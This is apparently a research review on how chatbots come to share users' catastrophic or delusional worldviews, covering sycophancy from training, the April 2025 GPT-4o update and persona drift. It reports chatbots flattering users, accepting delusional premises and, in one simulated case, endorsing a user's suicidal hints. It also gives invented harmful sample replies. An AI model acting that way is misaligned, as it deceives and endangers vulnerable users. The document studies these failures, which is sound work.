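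The girls' result is close to a feedback loop, and the reward of friendship may make it hard to leave. However, in *Clarifying co-rumination*, a study of 83 girls in early adolescence, co-rumination was associated with depressive symptoms at the time but didn't predict later changes in them. The sample was about a tenth the size of the 2007 study's, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

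Researchers have since divided co-rumination, like rumination, into brooding and reflection. Among 313 children and adolescents aged 9 to 17, co-brooding was related to more depressive symptoms in girls, both at the time and later. Earlier work had linked co-reflection, in which friends try to understand a problem together, to decreases in symptoms.

Adults co-ruminate too. In *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being*, Denson, Moulds and Grisham (2026) surveyed 495 people in the United Kingdom, aged 18 to 87. Those who co-ruminated more were less lonely and happier with their relationships, but also more anxious, though not more depressed or stressed. The effects were mostly small, and a one-time survey can't show whether co-ruminating made people anxious or anxious people co-ruminated more. Denson and colleagues mention climate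 activist groups as a possible setting for co-rumination, but they didn't study any.

No published study seems to have measured co-rumination with a chatbot, and the concept doesn't fully apply because a chatbot has no troubles of its own to share. *The daily relations of co-rumination and perseverative cognition* distinguishes co-rumination from verbal rumination, in which one person keeps disclosing problems and the listener doesn't encourage them to dwell. A conversation in which the chatbot only listens patiently fits verbal rumination, but one in which it keeps drawing out the user's despair is closer to co-rumination. The distinction may matter less than it seems, since people who ruminated aloud to a friend were highly anxious afterwards whether the friend's support was good or poor.

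Ruminating with another person may also affect mood differently from ruminating alone. *Rumination Versus Distraction* reports that when people did the standard rumination and distraction tasks in pairs, the usual difference in mood between the two tasks disappeared. The results for solitary rumination therefore may not apply directly to a conversation with a friend or a chatbot.

The most closely related studies of chatbots had mixed results. Dolan (2024), in *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests*, reported on research in which venting to a chatbot reduced anger and frustration but not loneliness. Researchers at Stanford (2026) studied people who used companion characters on Character.AI and found that opening up about personal issues left some of them feeling worse. Both findings could be true, because venting could relieve short-term anger even if a long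 attachment to a chatbot does harm. Neither study measured what happens when a user talks about the end of the world and the chatbot agrees that it is coming.

### Eco-anxiety

In 2017 the American Psychological Association described eco-anxiety as "a chronic fear of environmental doom". The term now usually also covers grief, anger and guilt, and most people who feel eco-anxiety are responding to something real.

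The best-known figures come from a survey published in 2021 by the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and colleagues, who questioned a thousand people aged 16 to 25 in each of ten countries. Of these, 59 percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 84 percent were at least moderately worried. More than 45 percent said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Three quarters found the future frightening, and 56 percent agreed that humanity is doomed.

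Most of the young people surveyed gave that last answer, but the survey couldn't separate those who firmly believed it and lived by it from those who only agreed with a short, bleak statement in a questionnaire. Still, the sentiment is so common that a chatbot that treated "we're doomed" as a psychiatric symptom would be wrong about a very large number of people.

In 2024 Eric Lewandowski and colleagues reported similar results from a survey of 15,793 Americans of the same ages. Of these, 57.9 percent were very or extremely worried, and 38.3 percent said their feelings harmed their daily lives. The second figure is lower than the 2021 average, but the earlier survey included countries such as India and the Philippines, where young people reported far more disruption than in Europe or the United States, so the difference doesn't mean that things have improved. Neither survey examined what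 happens when worried people talk to a chatbot about these feelings.

### Where alarm becomes distortion

A frightening belief can be accurate, exaggerated or delusional, and the same sentence can express all three. The table gives working distinctions.

| | Fit with the evidence | When contrary evidence appears |
|---|---|---|
| Justified alarm | The person is about as sure as the evidence allows | The belief changes with it |
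| Catastrophizing | The danger is possible, but the person overstates how likely or how final it is | The person can often see the exaggeration, though the fear may return |
| Overvalued idea | The belief is unreasonable and preoccupies the person | The person can admit that it might be wrong |
| Conspiracy belief | The person explains events by a powerful group's secret plot, usually on weak evidence | Believers may treat it as part of the cover-up |
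| Delusion | The belief is usually false, and the person's own community doesn't share it | The belief stays fixed |

The boundaries between these are not sharp. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual distinguishes an overvalued idea from a delusion by whether the person can acknowledge that the belief may not be true, and people can do that one day and not the next. Conspiracy beliefs can be held as firmly as delusions, and a few turn out to be correct. They usually differ from delusions in that people pick them up from others and hold them about the world at large, while a persecutory delusion tends to be about a plot against the believer. Soelberg had beliefs of both kinds, according to lawyers for his estate. He believed in a faked alien invasion, which is a scenario found in conspiracy theories, but he also believed that he had computer chips in his brain and that his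 mother was spying on him, which concerned him alone.

Long chatbot conversations make the last column harder to apply. A belief counts as fixed only if the person has kept it despite contrary evidence, and a user whose chatbot has agreed with her for two hundred messages may not have encountered any. Her certainty might be delusional, or she might change her mind at the first serious objection.

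Three features help sort real cases: calibration (whether the strength of the belief matches the evidence), response to evidence, and effect on daily life. They sometimes conflict, as three invented people show.

A climate scientist comes home upset from a conference and tells a chatbot that the world she studied to protect is being lost. Many of her colleagues share her outlook. When Damian Carrington of the Guardian surveyed 380 senior contributors to United Nations climate reports in 2024, almost 80 percent expected at least 2.5°C of warming, and only 6 percent thought the world would stay below 1.5°C. Her alarm is justified because it is calibrated. She expects severe damage because the evidence points to it, she would revise her forecast if emissions fell, and she knows that 2.5°C is better than 3°C. If grief keeps her from sleeping or working, she needs help with it, but her distress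 isn't evidence that her forecast is wrong. She can still catastrophize despite her expertise, and she has started to if she moves from "we will lose a great deal" to "nothing anyone does matters".

The second person is afraid that AI will end humanity. Calibration settles less in this case, because experts disagree widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median estimate was a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance at 10 percent or more. A man who puts the chance at 20 percent is well within the range of informed opinion, and a chatbot that calls his fear irrational is mistaken.

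How he responds to new evidence is more revealing. Suppose he becomes certain that everyone will be dead by March. If he reconsiders when someone questions the date, or once the date passes, he was probably catastrophizing. If each failed date only convinces him that the catastrophe has secretly begun, his belief resembles a delusion, even though it grew out of a serious concern. The belief's effect on his daily life can be misleading. Leaving a job to work on AI safety might be a reasonable response to a 20 percent risk, but refusing to see a dentist because there will be no next year assumes a certainty that the evidence doesn't support.

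The third person is certain that reality is a computer simulation, the theory that "Lee" and GPT-5 Instant built together. The idea is respectable philosophy. In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilizations survive long enough to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none that could run them choose to, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. He suggested spreading one's confidence roughly evenly among the three, so even the best-known argument for the theory doesn't justify certainty. The person's response to evidence is little use as a test, because a believer can attribute any observation to the simulation.

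The remaining test is how the belief affects daily life. A philosophy student who insists over dinner that nothing is real, then goes home to finish an essay and ring his mother, holds an overconfident opinion. Another man who is equally certain, but who also takes repeated number plates as messages to him, stops sleeping and decides that his family are only programs, should see a clinician soon. Both men could send a chatbot the same first message, and it could tell them apart only if the second man mentioned the number plates, the sleepless nights or his beliefs about his family.

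## Comforting the user and accepting the user's premise

Suppose a parent writes to a chatbot, "The climate is finished and my children have no future." The chatbot could comfort her, agree with her or help her plan for the end she expects, and all three replies could sound kind. It adopts her worldview when it treats her claim as true and builds on it. The table shows five steps toward this, with an invented reply for each.

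| Step | Reply to the parent |
|---|---|
| Acknowledging the feeling | "That's a frightening thought to live with, especially when you look at your children." |
| Leaving the claim open | "What have you seen or read that makes you think it's finished?" |
| Accepting the claim | "Yes, it's finished, and I'm sorry your children have to grow up in it." |
| Adding to it | "The harvests will probably fail before your youngest leaves school, and governments are hiding how soon." |
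| Recommending action from within it | "Then I'd stop saving for college. Take them out of school and enjoy the time you have left." |

The reply "Yes, it's finished" is the first to accept the user's premise. The two replies above it take no position on the climate, but they are incomplete because they leave her believing something that goes beyond the evidence. A fuller reply might acknowledge her fear and then tell her that serious damage is very likely, that its extent still depends on what people do, and that there will still be a future, though a harder one.

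If the parent asks how to close the college fund because her children won't need it, and the chatbot simply lists the forms, it has acted on her claim without ever stating it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts this kind of silent compliance as agreement. The Meta researchers built an automatic grader that sorts replies into seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 99 examples labelled by experts, the grader matched their judgement of whether a reply agreed inappropriately 92.9 percent of the time. When it made errors, it mostly confused neighbouring types, such as a neutral reply and a clarifying question.

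A hedged reply can also accept a claim. In one of the Meta team's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the chatbot replies that the science is complex and still debated. The evidence against that link is overwhelming, so this seemingly neutral reply makes the claim sound more credible than it is. Telling the parent that "scientists disagree about how many years we have left" would lend the same undue support to the parent's belief.

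A model that starts by comforting a user can accept the user's premise within a couple of sentences. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) collected Reddit discussions in which users described their experiences. When one user asked about a conflict with a colleague, ChatGPT called the user's feelings completely justified and then asserted that the colleague had been disrespectful. The user later decided they had read too much into things. "Understandable" would have been safer than "justified", since a fear can be understandable even when the thing feared isn't real.

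### Fiction, faith and half-truths

Some replies repeat a catastrophic claim without accepting it. If the parent asks for a story about the last family on Earth, its narrator can say that all is lost. Bhattacharjee and colleagues exempt text in a fictional character's voice for this reason. They also exempt text the chatbot writes on the user's behalf, which seems inconsistent with counting silent compliance as agreement. A resignation letter saying there is no future worth working for is in the user's voice, but writing it also helps her act on the belief. Her intended use of the text is probably a better guide than whose voice it is in. If she means to send the letter, the chatbot should at least discuss the decision with her first.

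Role-play is harder, because it may have no clear ending. Lawyers for Mathias Habib's family allege that ChatGPT played a philosophy mentor to him. A 15-year-old may take a fictional mentor's bleak remarks about life as real advice. One workable test is whether the chatbot stops role-playing when the user asks a sincere question or begins to make real decisions based on the story.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that a model should engage respectfully with claims that rest on faith or values, without validating or challenging them. A chatbot therefore needn't dispute a user's belief that God will one day end the world. It's different if she says that God has told her the date and chosen her alone to prepare for it, because the date is a prediction about the world and the private mission might worry a clinician. The Meta team has a separate label, "distorted", for claims that nobody can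 check but that have features of this sort, such as grandiose beliefs or the belief that large groups are coordinating against the user. A belief doesn't qualify merely because it is unusual or stigmatized.

The parent's message is partly true. Climate change will probably make her children's lives harder, but it doesn't follow that they are "finished" or have "no future". Agreeing with everything she says would endorse the exaggeration, while denying it all would get the science wrong and give her a good reason to ignore the chatbot's reassurance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also treat unwarranted objections as errors, and for each claim they estimate the harm of wrongly agreeing and of wrongly pushing back. The chatbot's reply has to agree with the accurate part of the parent's message and dispute the rest.

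### Why clinicians avoid both agreement and argument

Psychiatrists have long faced a version of this problem with patients who have delusions. Clinical guidance recommends non-collusive empathy. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) describes this as acknowledging the person's experience without agreeing with or reinforcing the delusion, then turning the conversation towards coping, safety and professional support. If a patient believes her neighbours are poisoning her water, a psychiatrist might say that it must be exhausting to feel afraid in her own kitchen, and ask how she has been sleeping. Offering to have the water tested for poison would risk colluding with the delusion.

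A clinician who agrees with a delusion lends it professional authority. Aquilina and colleagues linked accepting delusional premises to fewer safety interventions in simulated chatbot conversations. Blunt contradiction can also backfire by pushing a patient to defend the belief. In *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues (2014) recorded five psychiatrists at a hospital in Rome meeting 14 newly admitted patients. One psychiatrist asked a patient who believed they brought other people bad luck whether there was the slightest chance of exaggeration or error. "I am not wrong at all," the patient replied. Another psychiatrist asked a different patient whether a belief grew stronger under stress and weaker when the patient felt relaxed. The patient agreed that it did, which gave them common ground to discuss.

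The researchers found 296 passages in which a psychiatrist addressed a delusion. In 127, the psychiatrist was simply finding out what the patient believed and why. Psychiatrists questioned beliefs in 117 passages and explored emotions, behaviour or the reasons for admission in only 52, although the study's abstract describes questioning a belief as less common than exploring its impact. These psychiatrists evidently challenged delusions quite often. The study didn't follow the patients afterwards, so it can't show whether the challenges did any harm.

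Some clinicians avoid discussing a patient's delusions. *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation* reports that many still fear they will make a delusion worse by discussing it or responding with empathy, although many patients want to talk about their beliefs. A chatbot that answered every dark message with only a helpline number would make a similar mistake. *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* describes gentler alternatives to challenging a patient's logic. For example, a doctor might explain that stress from a divorce can cause breathing difficulties. The patient then has another explanation to consider without having to admit to being wrong.

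Some chatbots already come close to non-collusive empathy. Aquilina and colleagues tested six models with simulated users who had delusions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5 percent of their replies, while the four open-weight models did so in 41 to 61 percent. On a scale from 0 to 2 for dismissing the user's feelings, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.38, so a model can apparently avoid confirming a delusion without being especially cold. The dismissiveness scores are only roughly comparable, though, because human raters often disagreed about what counted as dismissive.

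The clinical guidance concerns delusions, and nothing in the parent's message suggests she has one. So a chatbot can probably offer her evidence sooner and more directly than a psychiatrist would in a first meeting with someone who believes worms are eating their organs.

### How training rewards agreement

In a common form of post-training called reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters read two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict how much raters would like a reply and score it accordingly. The chatbot then writes replies to many more messages, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

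Suppose raters compare two replies to the parent. Both comfort her, but one corrects her claim and the other agrees with it. If raters prefer the agreeing reply 55 times out of 100, the reward model learns to score agreement slightly higher. Training the chatbot on those scores then strengthens its tendency to agree with users, even if no rater wanted it to flatter them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters do favour agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well a reply matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature mattered with the formula

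P(raters prefer reply A to reply B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is +1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is a feature's weight, and σ converts the total into a probability. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters chose. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

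In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45 percent of the time. Human raters without internet access also sometimes chose the agreeing reply, and did so more often as the misconceptions got harder.

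The study found sycophancy in all five of the assistants it tested. When a user questioned its answers, for example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. Those models are long out of date, but the study still helps explain where sycophancy comes from. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which then increased some forms of the behaviour. Human preferences were therefore probably not the only source, since the model had already learned from human writing and from examples of good replies.

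In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues revisited the question with a stricter measure that separates agreement with valid claims from agreement with false or doubtful ones. They graded replies from three human preference datasets. In the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had sampled, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5 percent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from raters in five countries.

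Much of that preference for agreeable replies was harmless, because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while raters for Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one. How much agreement a model learns therefore depends on who rates the replies, what they read and what the developers ask them to judge. The common explanation that models learn flattery because people like it is too simple.

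Companies also use AI models as judges, and a judge's instructions can introduce the same bias. The Meta team asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small Llama model with rules that emphasized each value or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the emphasized values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained on the opposites. The gap had grown from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3 points. But the researchers had picked 20 values that were likely to encourage agreement, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

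### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

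OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had looked beneficial individually but had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked one reply, but a frightened user may well like a reply that leaves them worse off over the following month.

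OpenAI didn't catch the problem in ordinary testing. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

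The update lasted less than a week, so it explains little about conversations that went on for months. Christian Madison, for example, had already been using ChatGPT for months by the time of the update, according to her estate's lawyers. If they are right, the versions of GPT-4o before and after the update could also do serious harm.

### Training a model to be warm

If raters prefer a comforting manner, companies have a reason to train for it, and some do so deliberately. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how such training affects accuracy. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping their meaning. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model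 questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with known answers.

The warm models made more errors on all four kinds of question, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. (The abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points.) The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. The parent's message combines sadness with a claim that is partly wrong, so it resembles the conditions in which the warm models did worst. But the researchers tested single questions with definite answers, not conversations about despair.

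To check whether any extra training would have made the models less accurate, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. These cold models did about as well as the originals, and in some conditions better. Warm training also left general knowledge and mathematical ability nearly intact, except that the smallest model scored lower on a knowledge test. The warm models seem to have become worse at telling users things they might not want to hear.

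This finding doesn't show that comforting users always makes a model less accurate. The rewritten replies used in training were meant to preserve the original content, so they included few examples of kind disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though nobody has yet shown that this would preserve both qualities. Instructing a model to be warm also reduced accuracy in some tests, but less than training did and less consistently.

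### What a model does with information about the user

Most tests of sycophancy use a short message with no earlier conversation. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models that had a history with the user. They recruited 38 American college students, who used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks as they would any other. On average, each student sent 90 messages and built up about 34,000 tokens of conversation.

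Jain and colleagues distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery that protects the user's good opinion of themselves. Perspective sycophancy is reflecting the user's viewpoint too closely, perhaps without ever agreeing with a particular statement. A chatbot that assured the parent she was right to give up would show agreement sycophancy. If it explained each day's news to her as a sign of collapse, it would show perspective sycophancy, which is closer to sharing a worldview.

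To measure agreement, the researchers adapted ten stories from a Reddit forum, all of which readers had judged to show the storyteller in the wrong. Each story ended with a question about whether the user had been wrong, and a reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't hint at any fault. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without any context, and the change in percentage points when the model also received a student's conversations or a summary of them, like the memory profiles some chatbots keep.

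| Model | No context | With the student's conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a far larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which may explain much of the difference. Even conversations that had nothing to do with the student raised agreement, by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. The Llama figures are less reliable because many contexts made the model write gibberish and were discarded.

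Perspective sycophancy followed a different pattern. The students rated how closely explanations of ten political topics, including climate change, matched their own views on a scale from 1 to 4. Giving the model a student's conversations did not significantly change these ratings on average. But when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it had inferred nothing. The researchers tested only two models this way. Their results suggest that a model has to infer a user's beliefs before it can reflect them, so it has more opportunity to do so later in a conversation than in the first message.

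Bhattacharjee and colleagues got a broadly similar result for agreement when they tested 14 models with invented users. A one-paragraph profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Personal conversations without a profile raised it by about 2 points. A long technical conversation lowered it slightly, contrary to what Jain and colleagues found with unrelated text, so the effect of length evidently depends on the setting. The invented users revealed their preferences more clearly than real people do, so the effects are probably smaller in ordinary use.

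### What sycophancy leaves unexplained

Sycophancy alone would make a chatbot agree from its first reply, so it can't explain why the chatbot in the invented conversation about 1.5 degrees gave up its position only gradually. One answer is that the user makes a slightly bleaker claim each time and the chatbot always goes along, so its replies grow darker even though its tendency to agree stays the same. La Libre's account of Pierre fits this fairly well, because Eliza almost always went along with his reasoning. Sycophancy can also change the user's beliefs, and Aquilina and colleagues cite a Bayesian model in which it leads even an ideally rational person into a delusional spiral.

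Jain and colleagues tested whether the chatbot changes too by sending models the same Reddit stories with and without two weeks of earlier conversation. The replies of most models changed, so the tendency to agree isn't fixed. But the experiment didn't compare shorter histories with longer ones, so it can't show that agreement rises steadily as a conversation goes on. The students were also mostly asking about everyday matters such as coursework, so it can't show that a shared catastrophic belief has the same effect.

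Some of the reported behaviour is hard to describe as agreement. When Pierre worried about his wife and children, Eliza told him that they were dead, which he hadn't claimed. In one of Moore and colleagues' logs, the chatbot dismissed a user's doubts about AI sentience instead of agreeing with them. It may still have been pleasing a user who secretly wanted the belief to be true. But if sycophancy covers both agreeing with users and arguing them out of their doubts, it no longer predicts what a chatbot will do, and the earlier conversation is more useful for explaining the behaviour.

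## Persona drift and the weight of earlier messages

A long conversation can change a chatbot's replies in two ways that don't depend on pleasing the user. The model can move away from its trained assistant character, which is called persona drift. It can also pick up a pattern in the conversation and continue it, which is a form of in-context learning. Either might explain why a chatbot corrects a claim about the climate at the tenth message but builds on it at the two-hundredth.

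Researchers first studied a simpler kind of drift, in which a model stops following its system prompt. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) found that a model's attention to the system prompt faded during a conversation while its replies strayed from the instructions, though this doesn't prove that either caused the other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that when Llama 2 70B talked to itself, the drift was significant within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy may make the problem worse.

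Fading instructions can't be the whole explanation, because a model that stops following its system prompt may return to its trained character. This happened in an experiment in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), where researchers told three models to be cold or sarcastic. Over 100 turns, the cold ones became warmer and the sarcastic ones less hostile. A chatbot that joins a user in despair has instead moved away from its trained character.

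### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that trained character inside three models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All three are open-weight, so outside researchers can inspect their internal workings.

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to recognizable traits, such as sycophancy.

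The team drew up 275 roles, including editor, consultant, jester and ghost. For each role they had five system prompts, and they put the same 240 questions to every role, which gave 1,200 replies per role. The questions invited different answers from different characters (one asked how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work). A second model graded the replies, and the team dropped those that didn't express the role. They then averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a "role vector". They also collected replies to the same questions from each model in its normal character. The axis is a subtraction:

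Assistant Axis = average activation in the normal character − average of the role vectors

Roles such as consultant and evaluator lie towards one end of the Assistant Axis, and ghosts, hermits and bards lie towards the other. As a check, the team also ran a standard statistical analysis to find the direction along which the roles differed most. In the middle layer of each model, this direction's similarity to the Assistant Axis was above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

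To score a reply, the researchers average its activations and project the result onto the axis. This means multiplying each number in the average by the matching number in the axis and adding up the products. A high total means the model is close to its usual character.

They also added or subtracted multiples of the axis while the models were writing, a technique called steering. Models steered away from the Assistant end were more likely to invent a human life story or a new name for themselves. When the researchers steered harder, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose. This prose sounds a little like the talk of awakening in Moore and colleagues' logs, but nobody has measured activations in those conversations.

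### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues then tracked the models' positions through simulated conversations of up to 15 exchanges, with three larger models taking turns as the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI.

The models stayed close to their usual character in coding and writing conversations. In the other two kinds of conversation they moved well away from it, and this held for all three models and all three simulated users. The lowest scores followed messages in which the user disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model about its own nature, demanded to know what it experienced or asked for writing in a particular voice. Practical or technical questions and requests for a limited task kept the scores high.

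The study's four subjects didn't include the climate or the end of the world. A user who writes that she can't sleep because of the summer's fires is disclosing vulnerability, so her conversation might well cause drift.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mainly on the message it has just received. They used the meaning of each user message to predict the model's next position. The latest message alone explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This result counts against the slow slide that "drift" suggests. If their conclusion is right, scores may fall over a conversation because the user's messages become more emotional, and a practical question could bring the model back. In one role-play conversation, a run of requests for explanations did bring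 Qwen back to its normal range. However, some of the 53 to 77 percent probably reflects the mix of subjects, since a single message is usually enough to tell a coding session from a therapy-like one.

Two of the team's longer case studies resemble the reported cases of delusion in people. In the first, a simulated user insisted that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but its position on the axis fell as the user kept pushing. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen showed premise acceptance by replying, "You're not losing touch with reality," and then calling the user a pioneer.

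In the second conversation, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama 3.3 70B. Llama was cautious at first but later claimed a special relationship with the user, and its position slowly fell. The user stopped wanting to talk to anyone else and eventually hinted at suicide. Llama endorsed the idea and failed to recognize an emergency. This is less clearly a case of a shared worldview, since the conversation centred more on attachment than on any claim about the world.

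A model that has moved away from the Assistant persona doesn't always give harmful replies. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gave harmful replies more often. Lu and colleagues' interpretation is that drift makes harmful traits possible, and the new character determines which ones appear.

### Activation capping

If drift causes harmful replies, preventing it should reduce them. Lu and colleagues tested this with activation capping, which sets a minimum for the model's position on the axis. At each chosen layer, for every token, the software applies this rule:

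h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto the axis, and τ is the minimum projection allowed. Suppose τ is 10. If the projection is 12, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the projection is 7, the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the software adds 3v to h, which raises the projection to 10.

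The best results came from setting τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in the replies used to map the roles. The team capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They then used 1,100 prompts to tell the models to play characters willing to help with something harmful. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60 percent (Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50 percent). It did not noticeably lower the models' scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved them.

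The 60 percent figure therefore concerns requests for harmful help, and the evidence on delusion and despair comes from replaying individual conversations. With capping, Qwen discussed AI consciousness in a more measured way, and Llama suggested contact with other people and treated the user's hints as signs of serious distress. The replays repeated the user's original messages word for word, but a real user might have responded differently to more careful replies.

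### Style, judgement and larger models

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, reproduced the axis in Qwen 3 32B using only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis had a similarity of 0.964 to the published one. The axes they extracted in 30 other languages were less similar to the English one, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. The cap also transferred badly. A minimum set in English would have altered the model's average activations in all 30 other languages, even in conversations where nothing had gone wrong.

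A low score may not mean bad judgement. The end of the axis farthest from the Assistant includes many poets, mystics and dramatic traits, so a sad but accurate poem about the climate could score low. A calm, businesslike reply could also score high while accepting a false premise. For example, listing the forms for closing the parent's college fund is the kind of limited task that keeps a model near the Assistant end.

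Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, provide some evidence for this objection. They interrupted records of long coding sessions with unrelated questions, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. A model in a fresh chat tends to reply that it has no preferences, but after a long session it may name Python. The researchers scored this change from 0 to 3. When they steered Qwen back towards the Assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis, its activations recovered but its replies scored slightly worse. They tested only one layer and a few steering strengths, and whether a model names a favourite language is largely a matter of style. Capping did reduce harmful replies, so the axis must capture more than tone, but it is still unknown how much of a model's factual judgement it captures.

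Lu and colleagues note that they tested no frontier or reasoning models. Outside researchers can't measure activations in closed models, but they can look for drift in what those models write. Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from ten organizations on one long session, and 17 of the models changed by at least 0.3 points. In a September 2026 extension, Anthropic's Opus 5 changed most (1.2 points), OpenAI's GPT-6 barely changed, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell in between. Newer and larger models evidently vary a great deal in how much they change.

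In a larger test with 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly, which is another reason to doubt that the drift is gradual. But judges from five model families disagreed even about the direction of the average change. Coding is also where Lu and colleagues found little drift. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they can't be combined into a single estimate of how much models drift.

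Relying on simulated users is a further weakness. People read all of Lu and colleagues' transcripts to check that they sounded natural, but the team still calls for a study with human users.

### The transcript as evidence

If a language model is given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, it will probably give the French for it without being told to translate. This is in-context learning, in which the pattern in the context makes a translation the most likely continuation. Similarly, if a transcript shows a chatbot agreeing eleven times that society is about to end, the most likely twelfth reply also agrees, because the chatbot's own earlier replies are evidence of what comes next.

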